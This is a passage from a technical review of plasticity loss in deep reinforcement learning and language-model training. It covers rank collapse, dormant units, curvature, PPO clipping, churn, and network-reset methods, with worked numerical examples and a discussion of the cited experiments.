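The 2024 study made such direct changes and found several more mechanisms, the most surprising of which involves the size of the targets. The researchers first trained networks to predict fixed random numbers for MNIST images, with the same constant added to every target. They then trained the networks on new random targets. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks learned the new targets, even when these had the same constant added.

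Value functions naturally have large offsets. In the image task, an agent that always chooses correctly earns a reward of 1 at every step, so with a discount of 0.99 its values approach 100. A single wrong action lowers the value by only 1. The network has to represent this small difference on top of a large constant, and one dominant direction of its features represents the constant.

To see why this slows learning, suppose the features have two directions with scaled singular values of 100 and 1, and only the last layer trains. Under plain gradient descent, the speed of learning along a direction depends on the square of its singular value, which is 10,000 or 1 here. The learning rate must stay below about 2/10,000 for training to be stable along the dominant direction. At a rate of 1/10,000, halving the error along the other direction takes about 6,900 updates. The effective rank of these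 features is 1 because the larger singular value makes up just over 99% of the total, so in this case a low rank would be a side effect of large values.

An experiment that changed how the network represents values supports this explanation. Lyle and colleagues had the DQN agent predict probabilities over a grid of possible values instead of a single number. On a grid of whole numbers, for example, a target of 7.25 becomes a probability of 0.75 on 7 and 0.25 on 8. The network can then represent large values without large outputs. With a discount of 0.99, this change appeared to remove the loss of plasticity completely, whereas layer normalisation alone had not.

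A ReLU unit can also fail while staying active. If its preactivation is positive for every input, the unit passes it on unchanged. It still transmits gradients but no longer adds any nonlinearity, so the network can express fewer functions. Lyle and colleagues call such units "zombie units". They are hard to notice because they may be among the most active in their layer and so score high on Sokar and colleagues' measure. Leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope below zero, prevent units from dying but not from becoming linear.

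Growing weights are another problem. When the researchers trained several kinds of network on changing CIFAR-10 labels for 15 million steps, the weights grew as plasticity declined in every one. Large weights can make the loss very sensitive to small updates. If the weights grow more in some layers than in others, the same learning rate can be too high for one layer and too low for another.

Lyle and colleagues conclude that these mechanisms are partly independent, so fixing one can leave a network vulnerable to the others. In their synthetic tasks, combining layer normalisation with weight decay left almost no loss of plasticity. But in three networks that had lost plasticity in different ways, through large targets, dead ReLUs or trouble with leaky ReLUs, the gradients for different inputs all overlapped much more than in a fresh network. With this overlap, an update for one image also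 changes the predictions for many others, which makes them hard to fit separately.

### Curvature

Overlapping gradients affect the shape of the loss around the current weights. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this shape. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction in weight space. A large eigenvalue means that the slope changes quickly along that direction, and one near zero means that it barely changes.

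In the 2023 study, Lyle and colleagues tested whether gradient descent damages the shape of the loss or whether any movement away from the initial weights would do the same. They started two networks from the same weights. One trained on changing targets, while the other took steps of the same length in random directions. Curvature grew in both, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster in the trained network. Only the trained network reached a state where updates that helped with some inputs hurt others. The direction of the updates, not just the distance the weights moved, had made the network harder to train.

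Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, emphasise the Hessian's small eigenvalues instead. They trained a network on Continual ImageNet, a long sequence of tasks built from pairs of image classes, and computed the Hessian at the start of each new task. At task 50, many eigenvalues were clearly positive. By task 300, most were near zero and only a few remained well away from it.

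They explain the effect with a simplified ReLU network in which each unit's on-or-off pattern stays fixed. The relevant eigenvalues are those of the neural tangent kernel matrix, which records how much the gradients for different inputs overlap. Prakash and colleagues prove that these match the eigenvalues of a standard approximation to the Hessian. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ at each step, so after K steps the remaining fraction is

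(1 − ηλ)^K

After K = 100 training steps with step size η = 0.1, almost all of the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ = 1 is gone, but 99% remains along a direction with λ = 0.001. A network can therefore learn a new task in the available time only if most of its error lies along directions with large enough eigenvalues, so a network with fewer of these directions can learn fewer tasks.

The largest eigenvalues can grow while the rest collapse, and each change makes the other worse. Training becomes unstable unless the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue grows tenfold, the highest safe learning rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, and learning along all the other directions slows by the same factor.

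The collapse comes before the failure, since Prakash and colleagues measured it before training on the new task began. They also found that existing remedies with different aims all prevented the collapse. They designed L2-ER to target it more directly, by combining an L2 penalty on the weights with a term that keeps the effective rank of the features high. L2-ER matched or beat existing methods on several supervised and reinforcement-learning benchmarks.

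Even so, the change in curvature may reflect other damage rather than be a separate cause. A dead unit's weights have no effect on the loss, so each dead unit adds zeros to the Hessian. On a small task called Catch, Gulcehre and colleagues found that 92% of the Hessian's eigenvalues for a ReLU network were close to zero after 900,000 updates, which they attributed to dead units. Experiments with L2-ER can't show whether curvature is a separate cause, because L2-ER changes the curvature by changing the features and weights.

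### Slow or stuck?

Poor curvature suggests that a damaged network can still learn, only more slowly. Alternatively, the network may get trapped in a poor solution. Plotting its loss on new targets over the course of training should show which is right. A trapped network would stop improving while its loss was still high, but a slow one would keep improving.

Lyle and colleagues plotted these curves for copies of a DQN network taken from different points in training. Early copies reduced the loss quickly. Later copies reduced it more slowly and more erratically, but did not level off early at a high loss. The test lasted only 2,000 steps, so plateaus could still appear later, and it covered only one network design on one image task.

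Zhiqiang He defends the trapping account, arguing that weights that were optimal for an old task can be a poor local optimum for a new one, where gradient descent cannot improve them. The remaining weights have to compensate and may learn to suppress the outputs of trapped units, which would explain dormancy. On this view, the network keeps its general ability to learn and has trouble only with tasks similar to the old one.

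To test this, He took value networks that had trained with PPO for 20 million steps on the HalfCheetah running task, including one with many dormant units. Each network then had to learn an unrelated mathematical function of 17 variables, which matched its original number of inputs. The old networks learned the function about as well as new ones.

However, the experiment changed the inputs as well as the targets, since it trained on 1,000 randomly generated inputs instead of states the agent had visited. A ReLU that is off for every state of a running robot may well be on for random inputs, and could then learn again. By contrast, Sokar and colleagues' network with many dormant units failed to learn from a better agent on the same game.

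Other results contradict the claim that networks have trouble mainly with tasks similar to the previous one. Abbas and colleagues' Rainbow agent lost less plasticity when it switched between versions of one game than when it switched between different games. In the 2024 experiments on changing labels, replacing 1% of the labels did much less harm than replacing all of them.

The sampling method SWD, from *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, offers some support for the idea that learning slows down. It is designed to restore the size of the gradient, and it improved both SAC and TD3. But changing how often the agent samples each transition also changes the loss, so SWD could also free a trapped network.

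A network can be unable to learn a new task even when its features have high rank. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove this with an example in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Their network has features that distinguish 98 of 100 inputs perfectly, but all its units are off for the last two, and its last-layer weights are zero. The rank of the features is 98 out of a possible 100. Suppose the new task has a target of 1 for one of the last two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The network already outputs the correct value for the first 98 inputs. It is wrong on the last two, but the gradient is zero for every weight, so it never improves at any learning rate. A wide enough network with suitable random weights would remove almost all the error in a single step.

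### Predicting which networks can still learn

The example works because rank depends only on the inputs, while the ability to learn a task also depends on its targets. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses both, which they call optimisation readiness:

readiness = (‖g‖² / L) × (‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V))

Here L is the current loss on the new task, g is the gradient over all the data, and V is the variance of the gradient across small batches. The first factor is large when the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss. The second is close to 1 when the gradients from different batches point in similar directions, and close to 0 when noise dominates. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, one step reduces the loss by a fraction that is at least a fixed multiple of the readiness.

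Networks were saved at many points during two long sequences of supervised tasks. In one, a network with five units per layer was trained to track a slowly changing function. In the other, a larger network was trained to classify MNIST digits with scrambled pixels. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which of two saved networks would improve more over the next 100 steps on a new task. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

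| Measure | Slowly changing function | Scrambled MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98% | 90% |
| Effective rank of the features | 70% | 87% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 75% | 72% |
| Share of active units | 68% | 39% |

Feature rank was almost as good a predictor as readiness on the MNIST tasks, so a measure can be a useful warning without being the cause. The share of active units predicted worse than guessing there because networks with more active units tended to learn less. This is another correlation whose direction depends on the task.

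Readiness predicts well partly because it measures the gradient that training is about to follow. When the researchers tested the saved MNIST networks on scrambled pictures of clothing, the squared size of the gradient alone correctly predicted which network would learn faster over one step 96.5% of the time, compared with 97.1% for readiness. A weak or noisy gradient explains why the next steps achieve little, but it doesn't explain how the gradient became weak or noisy. All these tests used fixed labels, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent changes its own targets and data as it learns.

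### An experiment that could decide

Most remedies change several suspects at once. Weight decay shrinks the weights but also changes the outputs and the curvature, and a new activation function changes almost everything. A better experiment would alter one property of a failing network while leaving all its outputs the same, so that the agent's behaviour and its bootstrapped targets would not change at first either. For four of the candidates this is possible:

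| Suspected cause | Change that keeps every output the same |
|---|---|
| Low rank | Add a linear layer that evens out the nonzero singular values of the features, and adjust the last layer to compensate |
| Dormant units | Replace units that output exactly zero, and set their outgoing weights to zero |
| Large weights | Shrink the weights and multiply the output by a fixed constant |
| Adam's running averages | Reset them and leave the weights alone |

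The experimenter would train a DQN agent at a high replay ratio, save it shortly before its scores usually start to fall, and make several copies. Each copy would receive one of these changes, and all of them would continue training on the same recorded stream of data. Some copies should receive two or more changes, because independent mechanisms could each hold the agent back on their own. If replacing silent units helped but evening out the singular values did not, low rank would look like a symptom of dormancy. If only a combination helped, the case for several independent causes would be much stronger.

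The reverse test is equally important. Giving a healthy agent larger weights or more uneven singular values, again without changing its outputs, should make it learn worse if that property is a cause. The experiment should also test how well each copy learns new targets on the agent's own states, since an agent can score badly for reasons other than lost plasticity. Repeating the procedure with SAC, and in games with frequent rewards and games with rare ones, would show whether the cause is the same across these settings.

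## Does the failure need bootstrapping or a replay buffer?

DQN and SAC use both bootstrapping and a replay buffer, so their failures cannot show whether either is necessary. PPO is a better test because it discards each batch of experience after a few passes and does not train its policy network to match the agent's own value estimates. If the policy network's features still deteriorate, the failure does not require a replay buffer, and bootstrapping can have contributed only indirectly.

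### What PPO removes and what it keeps

PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. The advantage A measures the difference. For each action in the batch, the policy network maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5. Once its probability reaches 0.55, the objective stops rising and the action contributes no more gradient. This should keep each new policy close to the one that collected the data.

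The advantage depends on a value network V. PPO usually adds up a series of TD errors,

A = δ₀ + γλ δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and for a finished episode only the observed return minus V(s₀) remains. With λ = 0, the agent bootstraps after a single step. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, it bootstraps after about 20 steps on average.

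PPO therefore still involves some bootstrapping. The value network trains on partly bootstrapped targets, and its errors affect the policy through the advantages. In many PPO agents, the policy and value networks also share hidden layers, so the value targets shape the policy's features directly.

### Rank collapse in a policy network

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, kept the two networks separate in their main experiments. They trained PPO on six Atari games for 100 million steps and on four simulated bodies for 5 million, testing each body with both tanh units and ReLUs. The preactivations in the policy's last hidden layer grew in every task. The rank of the policy's features, which they define as the number of directions that hold 99% of the variance, fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of body and unit type. Performance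 collapsed in three games and on three bodies.

The value network does not seem to have started the collapse. In the game Phoenix, its rank was still high when the policy failed. In most tasks, its rank fell significantly only after the policy had got worse and rewards had become rarer. The exception was Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, where the value network's rank collapsed first. Both networks also got worse at fitting the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and the policy network's error on this test rose sharply around the time its rank collapsed.

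Moalla and colleagues compared four, six and eight passes over each batch on Atari, and agents collapsed earlier with more passes. They treat the extra passes as PPO's counterpart to a higher replay ratio, but extra passes also increase the total number of updates. Agents with the standard four passes also collapsed on Phoenix when trained for 200 million steps, which involves as many updates as eight passes over 100 million. The total amount of training may therefore matter as much as the reuse of each batch.

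This failure differs from entropy collapse, which is also common in policy-gradient agents. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. After entropy collapse, an agent almost always picks the same action in a given state, so it stops discovering alternatives. The agents with this failure on Atari had high entropy. Nearly all of the 512 units in their last hidden layer had died, which left only the constant bias terms to determine the output. The agents still tried every action, but with the same near-uniform probabilities in every state.

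### Why clipping stops protecting the policy

Clipping is meant to prevent such drastic changes, but it applies to each state separately. Once a state's probabilities reach the limit, clipping stops the updates from that state but not those from other states. This works if updates from different states hardly interfere with one another, but they do interfere when the states share features.

Moalla and colleagues show this with a network in which a single unit still works. Suppose the unit outputs 1 in state x and 3 in state y, two actions are initially equally likely, and the first has a positive advantage in both states. Updates from either state raise the first action's probability in both. The probability reaches the clipping limit of 0.55 in y when it is only 0.52 in x, so y stops contributing to the updates but x continues. By the time the probability in x reaches 0.55, the probability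 in y is 0.65, which is 29% above its original value, although clipping is meant to limit the increase to 10%. If the unit's outputs had opposite signs in the two states, updates from each state would partly undo those from the other.

The Atari runs fit this account. Probability ratios went far beyond the clipping limits when the policy's rank was in single digits, but showed no significant link with rank while the features were rich. Broken clipping therefore better explains why a collapse runs to completion than why the features began to deteriorate. The researchers restrict their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse.

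Their remedy, proximal feature optimisation (PFO), adds a penalty on changes to the features:

sum over the batch of ‖h(s) − h_old(s)‖²

Here h(s) is the vector of preactivations in the last hidden layer, and h_old(s) is its value when the agent collected the batch. The penalty uses preactivations because a dead ReLU passes back no gradient. With PFO, performance no longer collapsed on Phoenix or NameThisGame, fewer units died, the rank was higher, and the policy exceeded the clipping limits by less. Resetting Adam's running averages after each batch also raised the rank on Atari, but it did not prevent collapse. PFO also limits how far the policy can move, since the policy's outputs depend on these preactivations, so its success doesn't prove that low rank caused the collapse.

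A further experiment shows that value targets can damage a policy's features when rewards are rare. Sharing all hidden layers between the policy and value networks improved performance on Phoenix and NameThisGame, but on Gravitar the shared features collapsed completely. Hiding 90% of the rewards at random made sharing harmful on Phoenix as well. However, a policy network can also collapse when it shares no features with the value network.

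### Remedies that fail in PPO

Moalla and colleagues kept the task the same throughout each run. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed it between ten rounds of PPO training. Their main task was a small gridworld in which the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. They used three kinds of change:

- **Permute** scrambles the positions of the input pixels in a new way each round.
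- **Window** replaces the 100 training levels with 100 new ones from the same source.
- **Expand** adds 100 new levels and keeps the old ones.

They compared each remedy with a network that started afresh every round. For scrambled pixels, the table shows the change in reward since the first round. A p-value below 0.05 marks a statistically significant difference from the fresh network.

| Remedy | Training levels | Unseen levels |
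|---|---|---|
| None | Worse (p = 0.04) | Worse (p = 0.02) |
| CReLU | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| Plasticity injection | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p = 0.007) |
| Reset of the last layer | Worse (p = 0.04) | Worse (p = 0.04) |
| Layer normalisation | No clear difference (p = 0.45) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| L2 penalty | No clear difference (p = 0.94) | Worse (p = 0.02) |
| Shrink and perturb | No clear difference (p = 0.93) | No clear difference (p = 0.39) |
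| Soft shrink and perturb | No clear difference (p = 0.65) | No clear difference (p = 0.06) |
| Regenerative regularisation | No clear difference (p = 0.90) | No clear difference (p = 0.99) |

CReLU and resetting the last layer both failed here, although CReLU had preserved Rainbow's plasticity across a cycle of Atari games and last-layer resets had improved SPR. Plasticity injection, which freezes the old last layer and adds a fresh one whose contribution starts at zero, did worse than no remedy. A last-layer remedy was unlikely to help much with scrambled pixels, because the earlier layers have to learn a new arrangement of the input.

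The remedies that worked best pull the whole network back towards the state it started in, and Juliani and Ash call this class "regenerative". Regenerative regularisation penalises the distance between the weights and their initial values. Soft shrink and perturb changes every weight slightly after each update:

new weight = (1 − β) × old weight + β × freshly drawn weight

With β at one millionth, a million updates would shrink a weight to 37% of its value if training did not push it back. The fresh random draws largely cancel out, and the noise they add on their own never exceeds about 0.07% of the spread of a new network's weights. At this setting the method is therefore almost pure weight decay, and its success is little evidence of whether injecting new random weights helps.

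The results for the milder changes are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Juliani and Ash describe a clear decline when new levels replaced old ones, but their tests found no significant difference between the untreated gridworld agent and the fresh one (p = 0.47 on training levels and 0.40 on unseen ones). They also found no significant difference when new levels were added to the old ones. With five runs per condition, the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. Remedies succeeded and failed in a similar pattern in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, soft shrink-and-perturb and regenerative regularisation each raised the reward of a PPO agent with an exploration bonus, over 20 runs.

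These experiments show that PPO can lose plasticity without a replay buffer. They are a weaker test of whether the failure needs bootstrapping than Moalla and colleagues' experiments, because the gridworld and CoinRun agents used one network for both the policy and the values.

### Changes outside the batch

The interference that makes clipping ineffective can occur under any loss. An update on one batch also changes the network's outputs for data outside that batch, an effect called churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how churn in the values and churn in the policy amplify each other. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) links churn to loss of plasticity.

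For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in the output for a state x̄ outside the batch is about

−η × average over the batch of ( g(x̄) · g(x) ) × (slope of the loss at x)

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and η is the learning rate. The dot products are the entries of the neural tangent kernel matrix. If two states have gradients of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9, an update that raises the output for one by 0.1 raises the other by 0.09, whether or not that helps.

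Tang and colleagues argue that this creates a vicious cycle. While a network fits its first task, gradient descent tends to find solutions in which many states have similar gradients, so the kernel matrix loses rank. The next task then starts with more interference between states, which makes training less stable and lowers the rank further. The argument doesn't depend on bootstrapping or a replay buffer.

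C-CHAIN discourages churn, the change an update causes in outputs outside its own batch, by penalising the square of that change on a second batch. In tests on 24 sequences of tasks, including simulated bodies and generated games, it outperformed related methods in most of them. The penalty makes gradients for different states less alike, but it also adjusts the size of the steps, so the gains could come from either effect. Churn isn't always harmful, because a network that generalises correctly from one state to another also changes outputs outside the batch.

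### How widely the policy explores

For tasks with continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve. The network sets the curve's centre μ, and the standard deviation σ determines how widely actions vary around it. Grieco and colleagues argue that much of the plasticity loss in such agents occurs because σ shrinks.

The log-probability of an action a is −(a − μ)² / (2σ²) plus terms that do not depend on μ. Its slope with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², and a typical action lies about σ from the mean μ, so the slope is around 1/σ. The curvature is 1/σ². If σ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, gradients become 10 times larger and the curvature 100 times larger, so the highest safe learning rate is 100 times smaller. The researchers prove versions of these results for PPO's clipped objective, under some technical conditions. They also reset σ every 500 iterations while training a simulated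 robot arm, and the gradients and curvature changed with σ at close to the predicted rates.

Grieco and colleagues then used Dohare and colleagues' ant task, in which the floor's friction changes. In 100 runs per method, the remedies that best prevented collapse also kept σ largest. To test whether σ mattered, they made standard PPO follow the σ values recorded from an agent with improved Adam settings and an L2 penalty. Standard PPO then did about as well as that agent, without either remedy. They conclude that σ alone can explain why these remedies work.

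Sharp curvature is probably only part of the reason. When the researchers let σ shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ², the ant no longer collapsed, but its reward stayed just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. The gradient steps may have become too small, or the agent may have explored too little. A larger σ makes the loss less sharply curved, but it also gives the network more varied data.

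A test with the robot arm points to too little exploration as the cause. After training the arm to reach targets, Grieco and colleagues locked its base joint and reset σ to 1 without resetting the network's weights. The agent solved the altered task within 100 iterations and clearly outperformed agents that kept their small σ, in simulation and on a real arm. The network could evidently still learn once the agent explored more widely. But σ had also been reset regularly during these agents' earlier training, so they may never have suffered the damage that an ordinary run causes.

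### Language models

Reinforcement learning of language models often uses neither bootstrapping nor a replay buffer. Typically, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The popular algorithm GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, its baseline, from each reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so before rescaling the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. GRPO uses no value network, and it uses each batch for only a few updates.

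Researchers have measured entropy collapse in these models far more often than loss of plasticity. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model and found that its entropy fell rapidly under the default clipping limits. Reusing each batch for four updates instead of one sped up the fall. When they raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy rose instead, and the extra updates sped up the rise.

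Entropy collapse can stop learning even if the weights are undamaged. If all eight answers are the same wrong one, every advantage is zero and the model receives no gradient from the reward. Jin and colleagues also trained a model with a bonus that held entropy near its original level, and its accuracy on a competition benchmark kept rising past that of the model without the bonus. The model without the bonus had therefore probably stopped improving partly for lack of variety, but the experiment didn't test whether either model could learn something new.

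Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, come closer to the mechanism proposed for smaller agents. Their models became more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt during training, but after about 300 steps, the share of problems they could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell below that of the original model. Successive updates also caused increasingly large changes in the probabilities of answers outside the batch. The researchers infer that gradients for different problems were becoming more alike, as in the churn account. The link to lost plasticity is an inference from earlier work.

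*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tests this more directly. It trains a model by reinforcement learning on one task, then on a second, and compares the second phase with training that starts from the original model. Standard reinforcement learning on the first task made the second harder to learn. Shifting part of the adaptation to separate "fast weights" kept the main weights closer to the original model and preserved more of the model's ability to learn.

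Even this result has two possible explanations. The previously trained model's weights may have become harder to train, or its answers may have become less varied, so that it rarely produces a correct answer to the new task. Training both models to reproduce worked solutions to the second task would distinguish between these explanations. If the previously trained model still learned more slowly, the cause would be its weights. Many training runs also penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference model. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model relaxes this penalty but does not change the model's weights, so faster learning afterwards would not be evidence of restored plasticity.

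Ordinary language-model training involves no exploration, because the text supplies the targets. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in eight languages, one after another. After each cycle through these languages, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. All the models eventually learned it more slowly. The researchers also found a decline when the mixture of languages stayed constant. The changes were small. The largest model got a little over 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before it began to get worse.

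### Which ingredients are necessary?

| Training | Bootstrapped targets? | Replay buffer? | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, single games | Yes | Yes | Rank, and in most games the fit to new targets |
| PPO, separate policy network | Only through the advantages | No | Rank, and the fit to new targets |
| Language model, reinforcement learning | Usually not | No | Learning a second task |
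| Language model, next-token prediction | No | No | Learning a new language |

Loss of plasticity does not require a replay buffer. It does not require bootstrapping either, since it also occurs in next-token prediction and in the earlier experiments with changing image labels. It is still unknown whether PPO's policy network would collapse without any bootstrapping, because its advantages came from a value network trained with bootstrapping. Monte Carlo returns prevented rank collapse in Kumar and colleagues' offline Atari experiments, but the data and policy were fixed, so using these returns also kept the targets from changing.

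Bootstrapping does seem necessary for two more specific failures, value divergence and feature co-adaptation. Heavy reuse of data, rare rewards in shared networks and a shrinking σ make learning worse in some agents, but none is present in every case.

All the cases in the table involve long training by gradient descent from weights that earlier training has shaped. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) suggests that gradient descent itself matters. Its evolutionary methods, which change networks through random variation and selection, never lost rank in the neural tangent kernel. PPO lost rank on a set of gridworld tasks, even when ReDo kept almost all of its units active. Evolution also keeps adding randomness to the weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether this or the absence of gradient descent protects the network.

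A factorial experiment could separate these ingredients by varying four things independently in one agent with separate policy and value networks:

- **Value targets:** full returns or bootstrapped estimates.
- **Data:** only the latest batch or a large buffer.
- **Policy that collects the data:** fixed or improving.
- **Exploration:** a constant σ or one that the agent learns.

This gives 16 combinations. Each should receive the same total number of updates, so that more reuse does not again mean more training. Full returns stored in a buffer would come from old policies, so the experimenter would have to reset the simulator to the stored states and run the current policy from there. The same runs could supply the policy network with advantages that contain no bootstrapped estimate, which PPO experiments have so far lacked. At regular intervals, the experimenter would train copies of both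 networks to fit new targets, using the same set of states for every combination so that differences in exploration could not be mistaken for differences in plasticity.

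## What do resets repair?

Resets should help under almost every explanation, so their success is weak evidence for any one of them. Re-initialising all of SAC's networks removes large weights, dormant units and inflated value estimates at the same time. *AltNet* found that as plain SAC trained, its weights grew, more of its units went dormant and a measure of feature rank fell. Periodic resets counteracted all three trends.

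A full reset also discards the policy that was collecting the data. The new policy acts almost at random at first, so it visits states that the old one had learned to avoid, and the replay buffer becomes more varied. A better score after the reset may come from this better data rather than from a network that is better able to learn.

The explanations differ on when a reset should help:

| Explanation | What the reset repairs | What should follow |
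|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping lowers the rank | The features regain a high rank | The gain fades as the rank falls again |
| Primacy bias | The new network starts with a large, varied buffer | The first reset helps most, and later ones matter less |
| Loss of plasticity | Training restarts from weights that respond well to gradients | The agent needs repeated resets, and fresh weights help even if the predictions stay the same |
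| Value divergence | Value estimates return to a normal size | Resets help mainly where the estimates had exploded, and keeping the old predictions cancels the benefit |
| Reward is too weak a signal | Features that collapsed before the first reward recover | Resets help only once the buffer contains some reward |

### Which layers, and how often

Nikishin and colleagues found that the best number of layers to reset depends on the agent. On Atari, SPR did best when only the last of its five layers was reset. Resetting the last two was slightly worse, and resetting the whole network clearly hurt performance. DrQ did slightly better when its last three layers were reset than when only the last one was, while SAC, which receives state variables instead of images, could have its whole network reset. They conjecture that much of what an Atari agent learns is in its features, which take longer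 to relearn than those for the Control Suite.

The SPR result is hard to explain if the problem lies mainly in the features. Re-initialising the final linear layer leaves every hidden unit unchanged, so it cannot directly raise the features' rank or revive dormant units. The immediate repair must therefore be to the final layer itself. The features can still improve later, because the new final layer changes the gradients that reach the layers below.

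Deeper resets may help when exploration is hard. Kim, Shin and colleagues tested DQN on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023). Resetting all layers worked better than resetting the last two on the harder tasks, and marginally worse on the easier ones. A complete reset changes the policy most, so we would expect this pattern if part of the benefit came from exploration.

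Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets per run. In DrQ, the first reset helped most, as the primacy bias predicts, and on some tasks it was enough. Other tasks needed resets throughout training. Early overfitting explains the benefit of these later resets less well, because each new network starts with far more data than the previous one did.

Keeping the buffer is essential because a full reset erases everything else the agent has learned. For a while after the reset, the agent learns mostly from transitions that earlier policies collected, much like an offline agent. On the Cheetah running task, SAC regained its old score within a few thousand steps. This still took many updates, since 3,000 steps at 32 updates per step amount to 96,000 updates.

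### Making high replay ratios pay

The original SAC agent reset its networks every 200,000 environment steps. This allows 200,000 updates between resets at a replay ratio of 1, but 6.4 million at a ratio of 32. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, tied resets to the number of updates instead. They argue that a high replay ratio uses up a network's ability to learn before the agent has collected enough data, and that more frequent resets restore it.

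The software library nnabla-rl includes a version of their SAC agent that by default resets after every 2.56 million updates. At a replay ratio of 1, it would never reset in a run of a million steps. At a ratio of 32 it would reset every 80,000 steps, and at 128 every 20,000.

More updates cannot entirely replace new data. At around 100 updates per step, training is already close to offline learning. According to D'Oro, agents can make some updates offline but not too many, and even a tiny amount of data collected during training matters. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues later showed in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) that the data and computation needed to reach a given score trade off predictably, with the replay ratio setting the balance.

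On Atari, where resetting the whole network does damage, D'Oro and colleagues combined two kinds of reset in an agent called SR-SPR. It fully re-initialises the last layers and applies shrink and perturb to the convolutional layers, which process the image. Like the soft version that Juliani and Ash tested, shrink and perturb moves each weight a fraction α of the way towards a freshly drawn one, but it does so in a single jump every 40,000 updates. With SR-SPR's α of 0.2, an old weight of 3 and a fresh draw of 0.2 give a new weight of 2.44. The agent could train at replay ratios of up to 16 without getting worse. Its interquartile mean on Atari 100k was 0.631, compared with 0.478 for SPR with the original resets.

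Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, built on SR-SPR with a larger network, weight decay and harder resets. Their agent, BBF, uses α = 0.5, which would turn the weight of 3 into 1.6. It also changes its targets after each reset:

1. At first, each target adds up 10 real rewards before bootstrapping, and the discount is 0.97.
2. Over the next 10,000 updates, the number of rewards falls to 3 and the discount rises to 0.997.
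3. Both settings then stay fixed for 30,000 updates, until the next reset.

Longer sums of rewards speed up learning but make the final values less accurate, so BBF uses them only at the start. The schedule also makes a new network rely less on its own poor estimates, because a target with n rewards gives the bootstrapped estimate a weight of γⁿ, which rises from 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74 to 0.997³ ≈ 0.99.

BBF scored 1.045 on Atari 100k, where 1 is human level, with a replay ratio of 8. This was the best score on the benchmark in 2023, ahead of EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model and scored 1.020. *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) raised the score to 1.088 by adding a policy network to BBF, with a replay ratio of only 2.

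Resets account for only part of BBF's score. Removing them lowered it, as did weakening them from α = 0.5 to α = 0.2. But BBF's lead over SR-SPR was about 0.45 at every replay ratio, and it should have grown with the ratio if harder resets helped mainly by repairing the damage from extra updates. In runs ten times as long, at a replay ratio of 2, SR-SPR's advantage over plain SPR faded even though the resets continued, so the resets had helped SPR learn faster from scarce data but had not given it a lasting lead.

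### Fresh weights with the same predictions

A reset changes an agent's predictions and behaviour as well as its weights. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, found a way to supply fresh weights while leaving the predictions alone. They divide the network into an encoder φ (here the first three of Double DQN's five layers) and a head h (the last two). At a chosen moment, the agent freezes the head's weights θ and adds two new heads with identical random weights, θ′₁ and θ′₂. From then on, the output for input x is

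h(φ(x); θ) + h(φ(x); θ′₁) − h(φ(x); θ′₂)

Training changes only θ′₁ and the encoder. The frozen copy θ′₂ cancels the arbitrary initial output of θ′₁. Suppose the old head gives an action the value 7 and each new head gives it 0.3. The total is 7 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 7, the same as before. If training later moves the output of θ′₁ to 1.1, the total becomes 7.8.

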